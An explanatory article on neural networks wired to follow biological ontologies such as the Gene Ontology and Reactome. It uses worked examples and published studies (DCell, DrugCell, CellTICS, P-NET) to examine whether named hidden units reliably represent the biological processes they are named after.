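# Neural networks built on a known ontology: do their internal units have reliable meanings?

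## What does it mean to build a neural network on a known ontology?

An ontology-structured neural network is one whose internal units and connections follow an existing hierarchy of concepts. Each internal unit, or small group of units, stands for one concept, and connections run from each concept to the broader concepts above it. Most of these networks are used in biology. Their concepts are cell processes, cell structures or pathways (chains of molecular interactions), and the networks predict outcomes such as how fast a yeast cell will grow or whether a tumour will respond to a drug. Researchers have also tried the idea in image recognition and language models.

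Biologists usually call networks built on a known ontology "visible neural networks" or "biologically informed neural networks", but the vocabulary is unsettled. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a systematic review of 86 papers, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) also found the terms "knowledge-primed", "knowledge-guided" and "knowledge-based", all with roughly the same meaning.

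Ordinary neural networks often predict well, but nobody can say in advance what their internal units stand for. If every unit were named after a cell process, a biologist could look inside the network and see which processes a prediction was based on. But this works only if the names are right, and the designer chooses them before the network has computed anything.

### Hidden units

A neural network turns a list of numbers, its input, into an output by way of layers of simple units. For a yeast cell the input might be one number per gene: 1 if the experimenter has deleted the gene, 0 if the gene is intact. The units between input and output are hidden units. Each one multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

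a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input, and it becomes an input to the units of the next layer. Training sets the weights, which start at random values. A program then compares the network's output with the right answer on many examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

This procedure doesn't specify what a hidden unit should stand for. The error depends on the output, and many different arrangements inside the network give the same output. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer of an ordinary network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. So no particular unit is meant to represent DNA repair. Training might produce one unit that responds to damaged DNA repair, spread that information over many units, or not use it at all.

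Chen and Lu (2018), in *Making deep learning models transparent*, conclude that "we generally do not know" what such units encode. They add that the problem is harder in biology. In image recognition, a researcher can display the pattern that activates a unit and perhaps recognise it, but a pattern over thousands of genes has no familiar visual cues.

### The Gene Ontology

For these networks, an ontology is a curated hierarchy of concepts with recorded relations between them. The standard example is the Gene Ontology, a public database of what genes do. Its concepts, called terms, come in three kinds. A molecular function is an activity, such as catalysis, of a single gene product (usually a protein) or a complex of them. A cellular component is a place or structure in the cell, such as the mitochondrion. A biological process, such as DNA repair, is a larger programme to which many gene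 products contribute. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms, of which 25,699 are biological processes.

The database has two kinds of links, relations and annotations. Relations connect terms to each other, and the main ones are "is a" (one term is a subtype of another) and "part of" (one term is a step or piece of another). Annotations connect genes to terms. Each annotation is an evidence-backed statement that a gene's product has a particular function, is found in a particular place, or takes part in a particular process. Aleksander and colleagues report 1,135,364 annotations with direct experimental support, drawn from more than 185,000 publications.

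The result looks like a pyramid, with genes at the bottom and increasingly broad terms above them. For example, the yeast gene KIP1 encodes part of a protein machine called the kinesin complex. The term "kinesin complex" is below "microtubule-associated complex", which is below "cytoskeleton", the cell's internal scaffolding.

A term in the Gene Ontology can have several parents, so the ontology is not a strict tree. Its overview gives the example of "hexose biosynthetic process", the building of a certain class of sugars. This term's parents are "hexose metabolic process", because building is a form of metabolism, and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process", because a hexose is a kind of monosaccharide. A gene can also be assigned to several terms, because its product may do different jobs in different parts of the cell.

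The database also keeps changing. According to Aleksander and colleagues, the editors added 768 terms and withdrew 4,173, about a tenth of the total, between the releases of November 2022 and July 2025. A network built on the older release may well contain units named after terms the editors have since withdrawn.

### One unit for each term

To build a network on such a hierarchy, a designer gives each term its own hidden unit and allows a connection only where the ontology has a link. The 2025 review *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* gives the rule for neighbouring layers: the weight from term i to term j is free for training to set if i is a child of j, and otherwise stays at 0. In the formula for a single unit this amounts to putting a switch in front of each weight:

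a = f(m₁w₁x₁ + m₂w₂x₂ + … + b)

Each m is 1 if the ontology contains that link and 0 if it does not. The mask is the full table of these ones and zeros.

Deleting KIP1 in such a network changes the gene's input from 0 to 1. The change can reach the unit for the kinesin complex, then the units for the microtubule-associated complex and the cytoskeleton, and eventually the output, which predicts growth. A unit for a term with no path from KIP1 keeps the same activation. The swap that was harmless in an ordinary network is generally impossible here, because the units for DNA repair and the cytoskeleton have different genes beneath them.

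The mask records only whether a link exists in the ontology. It doesn't distinguish "is a" from "part of", and an ordinary annotation doesn't specify how much a process depends on a gene. The designer uses the ontology to fix some weights at zero, and training sets all the other parameters.

### From counted states to learned ones

Researchers first tried to connect hidden units with biology after training. In *Learning a hierarchical representation of the yeast transcriptomic machinery*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2016) built a network with four hidden layers without using the hierarchy of concepts to wire it. They trained it on more than a thousand sets of measurements of yeast gene activity, then examined whether what it had learned made biological sense.

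A different line of work began from the ontology. In *Translation of Genotype to Phenotype by a Hierarchy of Cell Subsystems*, Yu, Kramer and colleagues (2016) used the Gene Ontology to predict a yeast cell's phenotype (an observable trait, here growth) from its genotype (here, which genes it lacks). They gave each term in the ontology a state, the number of deleted genes at or below it, and called the full list of states the "ontotype". A random forest, a separate learning method that combines many decision trees, then learned to predict from the ontotype how far the growth of a strain with two deleted genes would depart from expectation.

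The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.35. The highest achievable correlation, estimated from repeated laboratory experiments, was 0.67. With a randomised ontology the correlation fell to 0.04, so the hierarchy evidently helped.

The ontotype is not a neural network. Its state for "DNA repair" has only one meaning because Yu and colleagues defined it as a count of deleted genes. They chose the count as a simple proof of principle and noted that the state could be computed in many other ways.

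Two years later, the same research group presented DCell, a neural network wired to follow 2,526 subsystems of a yeast cell, in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018). They trained it on several million genotypes and report that it simulates growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations. A University of California San Diego thesis, *Hierarchical Models of Biological Systems*, which calls the network DeepCell, adds that it outperformed the ontotype. But a term's state no longer had a definition fixed in advance, because training determined how it was computed from the genes below it.

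The approach spread quickly after that. In the same year, *A web server for comparative analysis of single-cell RNA-seq data* described a network structured like the Gene Ontology for comparing individual cells. The Ideker Lab, which built DCell, later developed DrugCell, which predicts how a tumour will respond to a drug based on the tumour's mutations. Selby and colleagues found that use of the approach grew strongly after 2020. Cancer was the main application (46 papers), and a handful of studies covered schizophrenia and COVID-19. By then the Gene Ontology was no longer the most common basis for these networks, and designers more often used Reactome or KEGG, two databases of pathways.

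### Three claims that need separate evidence

Descriptions of these networks tend to conflate three claims: that a person can read the wiring, that the predictions are accurate, and that a unit's activation reflects the thing the unit is named after.

Anyone can look up which units feed the unit for DNA repair, because the designer copied those links from a database. But many designers add ordinary layers on top of or between the named ones, and the wiring in those layers can't be read this way. Selby and colleagues list 35 models with fully connected hidden layers whose units have no biological names.

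Researchers routinely test how accurately these networks predict. Of the papers in the same review, 54 compared their network with a neural network that used no biological knowledge. The two usually performed about equally well, though the biological wiring sometimes did better. That is a respectable result for a network with far fewer connections, but it doesn't show that the units mean what their names say, since a network without named units can predict just as well.

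The claim that a unit's activation represents the state of a biological subsystem gives the approach its scientific interest, but it is also the claim most often made without argument. Ma and colleagues introduce visible networks as ones that "couple the model's inner workings to those of real systems". The Ideker Lab writes of "internal biological subsystems with states that can be queried". A query returns the activation of a unit, and calling that activation the state of a subsystem in a cell is a further step. Ma and colleagues do say that the mechanisms they read off DCell can be validated. Validation is the right kind of evidence, but how much it supports the claim depends on how many units it covers. *Strategies to include prior knowledge* is more cautious, saying that a user can find the units with a large influence on the output and "speculate" that their terms matter most.

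In a network that follows the ontology strictly, the activation of the DNA repair unit can depend only on genes that curators have placed under DNA repair. An ordinary network has no such restriction. But the unit could compute many different functions of those genes, and training favours one that helps to predict growth. Suppose some of the genes also have a role in cell division. If problems with cell division are what slows growth, the unit labelled "DNA repair" may respond mostly to those problems.

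### Four tests of a reliable meaning

A unit's name can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to split the claim that a unit represents what it is named after into separate claims that can be checked. The DNA repair unit can again serve as an example.

- Tracking: over many inputs, the activation rises and falls with an independent measurement of the named thing. For DNA repair this would be a laboratory measurement of repair in each yeast strain, one that played no part in training.
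- Purity: the activation carries little information about anything else. If someone can read the state of cell division from the repair unit, beyond what repair itself implies, the unit is impure.
- Stability: the activation is the same after retraining. Copies of the network that start from different random weights should give the unit the same pattern of activations over the same inputs, allowing for a change of scale or sign.
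- Intervention: setting the unit by hand changes the output as changing the real thing would. If the experimenter forces the unit to the value that stands for failed repair, the predicted growth should drop about as much as growth drops in a cell whose repair has failed.

None of these criteria has an agreed threshold, and a unit will usually meet them to a degree. Testing stability takes only computing time, but testing tracking requires measurements of the process itself, which are hard to get for thousands of terms.

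The ontotype's states are perfectly stable because each is a count of deleted genes, which involves no training. But they may not track anything in the cell. Deleting two genes that can compensate for each other may shut a process down, while deleting two minor ones may hardly disturb it, and the count is 2 in both cases.

Suppose the owner of an ice-cream kiosk trains a network to predict each day's sales from the date and the cloud cover, and labels one hidden unit "temperature". She compares its activation with a thermometer over a year. Both are high in July and low in January, so the unit does well on tracking. But the date also determines whether schools are closed, and children on holiday buy ice cream in most weather. Because training rewarded only accurate sales predictions, the unit's activation also rises during school holidays. It is as high on a chilly day in the Easter break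 as on a warm working day in June, so the unit fails on purity.

It would also mislead her if she set the unit to its heatwave value to estimate how a heatwave would affect sales, because the estimate would include some sales from the holiday crowd. Retraining might not expose the fault, since the same mixture of heat and holidays predicts sales well every time and ten copies of the network could all learn it.

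## How is the ontology turned into a network and trained?

To build a network on an ontology, a designer decides which terms and genes to keep, arranges the terms in layers, and copies the links between them into a mask. Each of these steps affects what a named unit can compute, and published designs handle them differently.

### Choosing terms and genes

Designers rarely use a whole ontology. DrugCell, the drug-response network, uses 2,086 of the Gene Ontology's more than 25,000 biological processes. The choice of genes limits the choice of terms, because a term with no measured genes beneath it would receive no input. To build DrugCell, Kuenzi, Park and colleagues kept the 15% of genes that mutate most often in cancer, which left 3,008 (*Predicting Drug Response and Synergy Using a Deep Learning Model*, 2020).

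Yin and Chen (2023), in *CellTICS*, prune by a different rule. Their network identifies a cell's type from the activity of its genes, and its hierarchy comes from the Reactome pathway database. For each cell type, they score all genes and select the 5% whose high activity is most specific to that type and the 10% whose low activity is most specific to it. They pool the genes selected for any cell type and remove every pathway that has no link to them.

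Pruning makes the network smaller but narrows what a unit can represent. A pathway unit in CellTICS receives input only from genes that already distinguish one cell type from another. If only three of a pathway's forty genes pass this selection, the unit is still named after the whole pathway.

The designer then connects each remaining gene to the most specific terms in its annotations. Direct connections to the broader terms are unnecessary because the gene's influence reaches them through the links between terms. The input value for each gene depends on the data. DCell marks a deleted gene with 1, DrugCell does the same for a mutated gene, and CellTICS uses the gene's level of activity. DrugGene, a later network based on DrugCell, combines each gene's mutations, activity and number of copies (Pang, Chen and Qin, 2024, *Prediction of anticancer drug sensitivity using an interpretable model*).

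### Layers and pass-through units

In the simplest kind of network, every connection runs from one layer to the next, but in an ontology one gene may be two steps below the top and another nine. Yin and Chen therefore put every gene the same number of steps from the top, using five levels by default. If a gene's path is too long, they drop the surplus pathways at the lower end and attach the gene to a pathway higher up. If the path is too short, they insert artificial nodes.

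Both adjustments have drawbacks. The pathways lost are the most specific ones, whose names best describe what a unit should represent. An artificial node, or pass-through unit, can alter the signal it carries. If it follows the same formula as the other units, it multiplies its input by a trainable weight, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function.

DrugGene avoids pass-through units by computing each term separately. It calculates a term's state from the values of its child terms and of the genes annotated directly to it, whatever level they come from.

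### The mask, with four genes and two pathways

For a network in regular layers, all the activations in one layer come from a single formula, which Yin and Chen give in nearly these symbols:

h = f((M∘W)x + b)

This formula applies the single-unit formula, with its switches, to a whole layer at once. The list x holds the values from the layer below, W holds the weights, M is the mask and b holds the constants. The symbol ∘ means that M and W are multiplied entry by entry. For f, Yin and Chen use tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

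In an example with four genes and two pathways, pathway A contains genes 1, 2 and 3, and pathway B contains genes 3 and 4, so they share gene 3. The weights below are invented, but training could have produced them.

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask M, pathway A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask M, pathway B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights W, pathway A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
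| Weights W, pathway B | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| M∘W, pathway A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| M∘W, pathway B | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Let the constants be −0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. An experimenter deletes genes 1 and 3, so x = (1, 0, 1, 0), and the two activations are:

A = tanh(0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3) = tanh(1.0) = 0.76

B = tanh(−0.6 + 0.1) = tanh(−0.5) = −0.46

Gene 1 has a weight of 0.3 towards pathway B in the table W, but the mask multiplies it by zero. Without the mask, B would have been tanh(−0.2), or about −0.20.

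Suppose the output, predicted growth, is 0.85 − 0.4A + 0.3B. For the strain with two deletions, this gives 0.41. With all four genes intact, A is −0.29 and B is 0.10, so predicted growth is 1.00.

Now suppose the laboratory measured growth of 0.30 for this strain. The prediction was too high, and the training program changes each weight in proportion to

δᵢ × Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ

where j is the gene, i is the pathway, and δᵢ is how strongly the error depends on the sum entering unit i. Where the mask is 0, the product is 0, so a blocked weight has no effect and the error never changes it. The product is also 0 for an intact gene, so this strain changes only the weights from genes 1 and 3.

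Gene 3 has two free weights, one to A and one to B, and the program adjusts both. Training alone therefore determines how much of the gene's effect on growth goes through each pathway.

In a real network, almost every entry in the mask is zero. *Deep GONet*, a network that predicts phenotypes from gene activity, has 54,675 inputs and six layers of Gene Ontology terms. Fully connecting neighbouring layers would take 90.1 million connections. The Gene Ontology contains about 48,000 of these, or roughly one in 1,900.

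### DCell: a group of neurons for each subsystem

DCell follows the same principle on a larger scale, but each of its 2,526 yeast subsystems has a group of 20 to 1,075 neurons instead of a single unit. The hierarchy is twelve layers deep, and the output is one neuron for growth. Ma and colleagues chose groups because a part of a cell often has several functions, so a single number may not be enough to describe its state.

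When each term has a group of neurons, the mask applies to whole groups. If the ontology links a child to a parent, every neuron in the child's group connects to every neuron in the parent's group, and otherwise none do. A link between two groups of 20 neurons has 400 free weights. The ontology names the group as a whole and doesn't assign roles to individual neurons.

The training data came from yeast strains with one or two deleted genes. According to *Technologies for whole‐cell modeling*, a review of attempts to simulate entire cells, a robotic system automated the making of the strains with two deletions. The review reports 23 million measurements, well above the "several million genotypes" that Ma and colleagues report for training.

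Either number is very large by biological standards, but each strain is missing only one or two genes and changes the activations of only the subsystems above them. The training data therefore included many examples of slight damage to the DNA repair group, but none in which five repair genes were missing at once. A researcher can still delete five genes in the simulation, but the resulting state is an extrapolation from those milder cases.

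### An extra target for every term

A term near the bottom of a deep hierarchy affects the output only through many later steps, so the error gives it a weak and indirect training signal. Networks of the DCell family compensate by making every term predict the outcome on its own as well. Pang and colleagues write out the calculation for DrugGene. The state of a term t is

O(t) = BatchNorm(tanh(W(t)V(t) + b(t)))

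where V(t) is the list of values from the term's children and directly annotated genes. BatchNorm, short for batch normalisation, shifts and rescales each neuron's values relative to the other examples in the same batch of training data.

For each term, a small linear formula then predicts the final outcome from O(t) alone. The quantity that training reduces is, in simplified form:

error at the top term + α × (sum of the errors at all other terms) + λ × (size of the weights)

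Each error is the squared difference between a prediction and the measured outcome. The number α sets how much the intermediate predictions count, and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

The extra errors give even the lowest terms a direct training signal. They also ensure that a linear formula can predict the outcome from each term's state, as far as the term's genes allow. But every term has the same target. In DrugGene, that target is the cell line's sensitivity to the drug, so even the DNA repair group is trained without any measurement of DNA repair.

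In the kiosk example, this would be like training the "temperature" unit to predict ice-cream sales by itself, which would push it to encode the school holidays as well. An extra target of this kind can move a unit away from its concept as easily as towards it, depending on what else the genes beneath it do.

Yin and Chen's CellTICS adds a layer after each hidden layer to predict the cell type from all the pathways at that level. The final answer is a vote among these predictions, whereas DrugGene uses its intermediate predictions only to train the terms. Both networks train the intermediate predictions to match the final outcome, not a measurement of the named process.

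### DrugCell's two branches and P-NET's single units

A tumour's response to a drug depends on both the tumour and the drug, but the Gene Ontology describes only the tumour's biology, so Kuenzi and colleagues gave DrugCell two branches. The first is built from the 2,086 biological processes, with six neurons for each (12,516 in total). Its input is the list of mutated genes in a cancer cell line, a population of tumour cells grown in the laboratory. The second is an ordinary network without named units. Its input is the drug's Morgan fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros that records which molecular fragments the drug contains. One further layer combines the outputs of the two branches, and the network then predicts how well the cells survive over a range of doses.

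The branches meet only at the end, so the biological branch receives no information about the drug. For a given cell line, the six activations for DNA repair are the same whether the drug damages DNA or does something unrelated. A researcher can't find out how a particular drug works from these activations alone, and has to relate them to the measured responses to that drug.

Kuenzi and colleagues trained DrugCell on 509,294 pairs of cell lines and drugs, covering 1,235 cell lines and 684 drugs. The correlation between predicted and measured response was 0.80 over all pairs. Calculated for each drug separately, it had a median of 0.37, ranged from −0.29 to 0.83, and exceeded 0.5 for 30% of the drugs. The overall correlation is probably higher because some drugs kill most cells and others kill few, so much of the correlation can come from telling drugs apart. The single-drug correlations matter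 more for the named units, since only the biological branch distinguishes one cell line from another. For a drug near the bottom of the range, the network doesn't predict the real response, so the named units can explain little about it.

P-NET, a network for prostate cancer, has a simpler layout, with one unit for each gene and one for each Reactome pathway. Its inputs describe mutations and changes in the number of copies of each gene, and its output classifies the disease as either a primary tumour or a cancer that has spread and resists treatment. Each pathway's activation is a single number, which a researcher can compare directly between patients. But that number has to contain everything the higher layers use from the pathway. If a pathway has two functions that matter for the prediction, its unit has to blend them, whereas a DrugCell group could in principle represent them separately.

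### Autoencoders with a masked decoder

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that list. VEGA and OntoVAE are autoencoders for gene activity whose decoders follow biological knowledge. Both are variational autoencoders, meaning that the encoder produces a range of likely values for each number instead of one exact value, and that training also penalises values far from a standard bell curve.

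In VEGA, each number in the compressed list stands for a set of genes, such as a pathway. The mask lets that number influence the reconstruction of only the genes in that set. OntoVAE extends this to several layers, so its decoder runs from broad terms through narrower ones to the genes. Neither network needs a measured outcome such as growth, because both are trained to reconstruct gene activity.

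In DCell, a group can depend only on the genes beneath it. VEGA and OntoVAE don't guarantee this, because their encoders are ordinary networks. The number labelled "DNA repair" can depend on any gene in the input, and the mask restricts only which genes that number can help reconstruct. Training encourages the number to summarise variation that the repair genes share, which is a reasonable way to define a pathway's activity. But if cell division causes most of that shared variation, the encoder can estimate it from cell-division genes, and the number will still be labelled "DNA repair".

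### Reading a unit by its activation

The most direct way to interpret a named unit is to look at its activation. According to the review *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, a researcher can infer that a deletion strongly affects a DCell subsystem if the subsystem's neurons have high outputs under that deletion.

The four-gene example shows why high outputs alone are a poor guide. Deleting genes 1 and 3 raised A from −0.29 to 0.76 and lowered B from 0.10 to −0.46. Both pathways lost genes, but only A ended up high. The sign is arbitrary because tanh is symmetrical about zero. Reversing the signs of B's constant and of every weight into and out of B changes B to 0.46 but leaves the predicted growth at 0.41. It is safer to compare the activation with its value in an intact cell, and to ignore the direction of the change unless something else determines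 the sign.

The same problem affects the score that Yin and Chen use to find important pathways. For each pathway, they average the activation over all cells of each type and subtract the second-highest average from the highest. If the difference exceeds 0.1, they call the pathway important for the cell type with the highest average. If the averages for three cell types are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, the score is 0.80 and the pathway counts as important for the first type. With the signs reversed, the averages are −0.90, −0.10 and −0.05, so the score is 0.05 and the pathway counts as unimportant. The two networks make identical predictions, and if the starting weights are spread evenly around zero, training is equally likely to produce either.

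Groups of neurons are harder to interpret because they don't give a single number to compare. Kuenzi and colleagues condensed the six neurons of a DrugCell group into two principal components, the two weighted sums that capture the most variation among cell lines. They plotted each cell line as a point and coloured it by its response to a drug. The plot can show whether sensitive and resistant cells separate, but its axes have no biological names.

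### Reading a unit by its contribution: DeepLIFT and SHAP

An importance score measures how much a unit contributes to the prediction, which may differ a good deal from the size of its activation. DeepLIFT and SHAP can compute these scores for almost any neural network.

DeepLIFT compares the network's output for an input with its output for a chosen reference input, and divides the difference among the units. If the reference in the example is the cell with no deletions, predicted growth falls by 0.59. The activation of A rises by 1.05, which the output formula multiplies by −0.4, so A's share is −0.42. The activation of B falls by 0.56, which the formula multiplies by 0.3, so B's share is −0.17. Reversing the signs around B wouldn't change these shares, so DeepLIFT avoids the problem that affects raw activations. But the shares depend on the reference. If the reference were a strain that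 already lacked gene 3, B's share would be zero.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average change in the total when that member joins, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. The two deleted genes have two possible orders. Deleting gene 1 first lowers predicted growth by 0.30, and deleting it after gene 3 lowers growth by 0.23, so gene 1's share is −0.26. Gene 3's share is −0.33, and the two again add up to −0.59. The number of orders grows rapidly with the number of genes, so in practice programs estimate the average from a sample or use approximations.

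Neither calculation uses the names of the units, so swapping the labels "pathway A" and "pathway B" would leave every unit's share unchanged. The methods help identify which units the prediction depends on, but the interpretation of those units still comes from the ontology.

### RLIPP: does a subsystem improve on its children?

For DCell, Ma and colleagues introduced a measure called relative local improvement in predictive power (RLIPP). It compares how well a subsystem's state predicts the outcome with how well the states of its child subsystems predict it.

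To calculate it, a researcher fits two linear regressions. The first predicts growth from the neurons of subsystem t, and the second predicts growth from the neurons of all its children together. Let ρ(t) be the correlation between the first set of predictions and measured growth, and ρ(children) the correlation for the second. Written as a relative gain, as the name suggests, the score is

RLIPP(t) = (ρ(t) − ρ(children)) / ρ(children)

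If the children's neurons give a correlation of 0.30 and the subsystem's own neurons give 0.45, RLIPP is 0.5, a gain of 50%. The ratio of the two correlations is always 1 higher than RLIPP, so it would rank the subsystems in the same order.

A subsystem that predicts growth very well can still score zero if its children's neurons predict growth equally well. To score highly, it has to combine its inputs in a way that a linear regression on the children can't, for instance when two processes back each other up and the cell grows slowly only if both fail. Ma and colleagues report that Boolean logic (rules made of "and", "or" and "not") governs some of DCell's mechanisms.

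Kuenzi and colleagues found something similar for etoposide, a cancer drug that damages DNA. They approximated part of DrugCell's calculation with a logical rule on six genes in two signalling pathways. None of the six genes alone had an odds ratio above 2 for predicting the response, where 1 means no association. The combined rule had an odds ratio of 7.8, and the full network had one of 14.3.

RLIPP is a ratio, so it can be high even when the correlations it compares are weak. If the children's correlation is 0.02 and the subsystem's is 0.24, RLIPP is 11. Kuenzi and colleagues treat scores above 10 as relatively high, and 1,467 of DrugCell's 2,086 subsystems scored above 10 for at least one drug. That count is less impressive than it sounds, because each subsystem was scored on hundreds of drugs.

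Importance was more concentrated in DCell. Ma and colleagues found that 484 subsystems account for 80% of the importance for predicting growth. They report this as 21% of the subsystems, but 484 is 19% of 2,526, so the percentage seems to refer to a smaller total of about 2,300. With either total, most of the named units add little to the prediction. Some may still be needed to relay information, which RLIPP does not count toward importance.

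Even when a unit scores highly, researchers still have to interpret its name, which curators chose for another purpose. Trametinib is a cancer drug that blocks MEK1, a protein in a chain of growth signals called the MAPK cascade. One of DrugCell's top subsystems for trametinib was "labyrinthine development", a term for the growth of part of the placenta. Kuenzi and colleagues were puzzled until they looked at its genes, which included MAP2K1, the gene for MEK1, and several others from the same cascade. The unit was sensibly connected to the drug through these genes, even though its name suggested an unrelated organ.

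## What have perturbation experiments shown about the named units?

In a perturbation experiment, a researcher changes one thing and records what follows. To study an ontology-structured network, the researcher may change an input, a living cell, or a hidden unit, and can use each to answer a different question about what the units mean.

### Changing a gene, a cell or a hidden unit

In a simulated deletion, researchers change the input for one gene from 0 to 1 and follow the change through the network. This takes almost no compute and shows exactly what the network computes. But it involves no cell, so it can't show by itself that a unit tracks a process in a cell. Testing that also requires measurements of the named process in a strain with the same deletion. Comparing the unit's values with such measurements can also reveal impurity, for instance if the DNA repair unit takes very different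 values in two strains that repair DNA equally well. Repeating the simulated deletion in replicate networks tests stability.

In a laboratory experiment, researchers delete a gene in a real cell or block a protein with a drug. What this reveals about a unit depends on what they measure afterwards. If they measure DNA repair, they can compare the result with the activation of the DNA repair unit. They can compare a measurement of growth only with the network's output, which they could also do for a network without named units.

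Setting a hidden unit by hand is the only one of these that directly tests intervention. In the example with four genes and two pathways, predicted growth was 0.85 − 0.4A + 0.3B, which gave 1.00 for the intact cell. Forcing A to 0.76 while leaving B at its normal value lowers the prediction to 0.58. Checking this prediction requires a strain in which pathway A has failed and pathway B is untouched. The strain that produced A = 0.76 is unsuitable because it lacks gene 3, which belongs to both pathways. A strain without genes 1 and 2 comes close. For that strain, the network computes A = 0.72 and predicts growth of 0.59. If the real strain grew at 0.9, the unit would have failed the test. In a real ontology, many genes belong to many processes, so a strain that disrupts only one of them may not exist.

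### Two pairs of yeast genes

The evidence for DCell began with worked examples, two of which Chen and Lu describe. One is the simulated deletion of PMT1 and IRE1. PMT1 encodes an enzyme that attaches sugars to new proteins in the endoplasmic reticulum, where many proteins fold. IRE1 encodes a sensor that detects unfolded proteins there and switches on a stress response called the unfolded protein response. DCell predicted a negative genetic interaction, meaning that cells without both genes grow more slowly than expected from the two single deletions. The other example is the deletion of REV7 and RAD57, which help the cell cope with damaged DNA in different ways, and for which DCell predicted slow growth.

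Chen and Lu report that both predictions agreed with independent experiments, but two illustrative cases don't provide a success rate. Both predictions are also about growth, which DCell was trained to predict from millions of measurements, so an ordinary network trained on the same data could have made them. A biologist who knew what PMT1 and IRE1 do might also have guessed the first prediction.

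Unlike a rival without named units, DCell gives an account of which subsystem carried the effect, and that account needs its own test. The unfolded protein response is a good candidate because biologists can measure it directly. They link the gene for a green fluorescent protein to a DNA switch that the response turns on, and they correct for general changes in gene activity with a red protein that the cell makes all the time. Deleting PMT1 should raise the green signal because badly folded proteins accumulate, while deleting IRE1 should shut it off because the sensor is gone. A unit that tracks the response must therefore move in opposite directions for these two deletions. A unit that only tracks damage that affects growth could move the same way for both and still predict that the double deletion is harmful.

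Some of DCell's units have no curated name. Besides the Gene Ontology, the network used CliXO, a hierarchy that an algorithm derives from data on genes. Chen and Lu credit Ma and colleagues with validating CliXO terms that nobody had documented before. Validating such a term supports the grouping of its genes but can't support a name, since the term had none.

The Boolean rules that Ma and colleagues found also come from simulation. Suppose a parent subsystem's state changes only when both of its children's states have changed. A researcher can establish this by running the network on each combination of intact and disrupted children, and the resulting "and" rule correctly describes the network. Testing whether the cell follows the same rule requires real strains for each combination and a measurement of the parent process in all of them.

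Kuenzi and colleagues approximated the effect of the drug etoposide with a rule on six genes, and partly checked the rule against real cell lines. For each combination of states in the two signalling pathways, they tabulated the percentage of cell lines that were sensitive or resistant. These responses came from the same drug screens that supplied DrugCell's training data, so the table is better evidence that the rule summarises those data than that it would hold for new cells. The table also records survival, so it doesn't show whether either pathway was active.

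### Protein measurements across DrugCell's subsystems

The broadest comparison between named units and measured biology is in the DrugCell paper. Kuenzi and colleagues adapted it from an analysis of gene activity that the same laboratory had piloted on DCell. Their data covered 899 cancer cell lines and came from reverse-phase protein arrays, which measure the amounts of selected proteins and of their phosphorylated forms. (Phosphorylation is the attachment of a phosphate group, which cells use to switch many proteins on or off.)

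They defined each subsystem's activity as the sum of the signals from all its measured proteins and phosphorylation sites. They then trained a random forest to predict this activity from the subsystem's six neurons in DrugCell. As a control, they trained other random forests to predict the summed signal for random gene sets of the same size.

Most of the subsystems correlated well with their measured activity, including those for proteolysis, PI3K signalling and cell-cycle arrest. The state of "regulation of MAPK cascade", for example, correlated with the phosphorylation of ERK1 and ERK2, a standard sign that this growth-signalling chain is active. The remaining subsystems correlated poorly and formed a separate cluster, rather than the tail of a single distribution.

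This is the best evidence for the named units of DrugCell. It covers the network rather than a few selected units, and the protein measurements played no part in training DrugCell. But it doesn't show tracking in the strict sense, because the random forest was trained on the protein measurements and could combine the six neurons in whatever way best predicted them. In the kiosk example, this would be like fitting a formula that extracts the thermometer reading from the "temperature" unit. The formula might succeed even if the unit also responded to school holidays, so the comparison can't detect whether a unit also responds to other things.

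The measure of activity is also crude. It sums the signals, so every phosphorylation counts as an increase in activity, even though some phosphorylations switch a protein off.

The control with random gene sets rules out the explanation that DrugCell's neurons predict the total for any collection of proteins equally well. It leaves open whether neurons from an unrelated subsystem, or the input mutations alone, might predict MAPK activity just as accurately. The second possibility is a real concern because mutations in a single gene, BRAF, are well known to activate the MAPK cascade. Kuenzi and colleagues found that DrugCell's summary of each cell line separated those with BRAF mutations from the rest. Someone who knew which lines had such a mutation could make a fair guess at their ERK phosphorylation without a neural network.

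### From subsystem scores to drug combinations

DrugCell's laboratory tests were based on the theory that two drugs are synergistic (more effective together than their separate effects would suggest) if they block separate pathways that serve the same essential function. Kuenzi and colleagues assumed that a subsystem with a high RLIPP score for one drug represents a pathway parallel to the one that drug blocks. If so, a second drug aimed at that subsystem should strengthen the first drug's effect.

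They began with paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug that acts on the cell's internal scaffolding. The highest-scoring subsystems for paclitaxel included unexpectedly many metabolic ones, such as "response to cAMP", "response to glucose" and "insulin secretion in response to glucose". They therefore combined paclitaxel with 2-deoxyglucose, which blocks the breakdown of sugar, in the lung tumour cell line A427. The combination killed substantially more cells than either compound alone.

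The experiment was only loosely connected to the unit. Lung tumour cells don't regulate blood sugar by secreting insulin, so the unit's name can't be taken literally for A427. A theme shared by several unit names led to the experiment, and someone else could find a different theme in the same list.

The second-highest-ranked subsystem for paclitaxel concerned ubiquitin, a tag that marks proteins for destruction. Kuenzi and colleagues found that bortezomib, a drug that blocks this destruction, worked against paclitaxel. They considered this antagonism consistent with other findings on how ubiquitin affects sugar metabolism, and they may be right. But if synergy and antagonism both count as evidence for a subsystem, only a lack of interaction could count against it.

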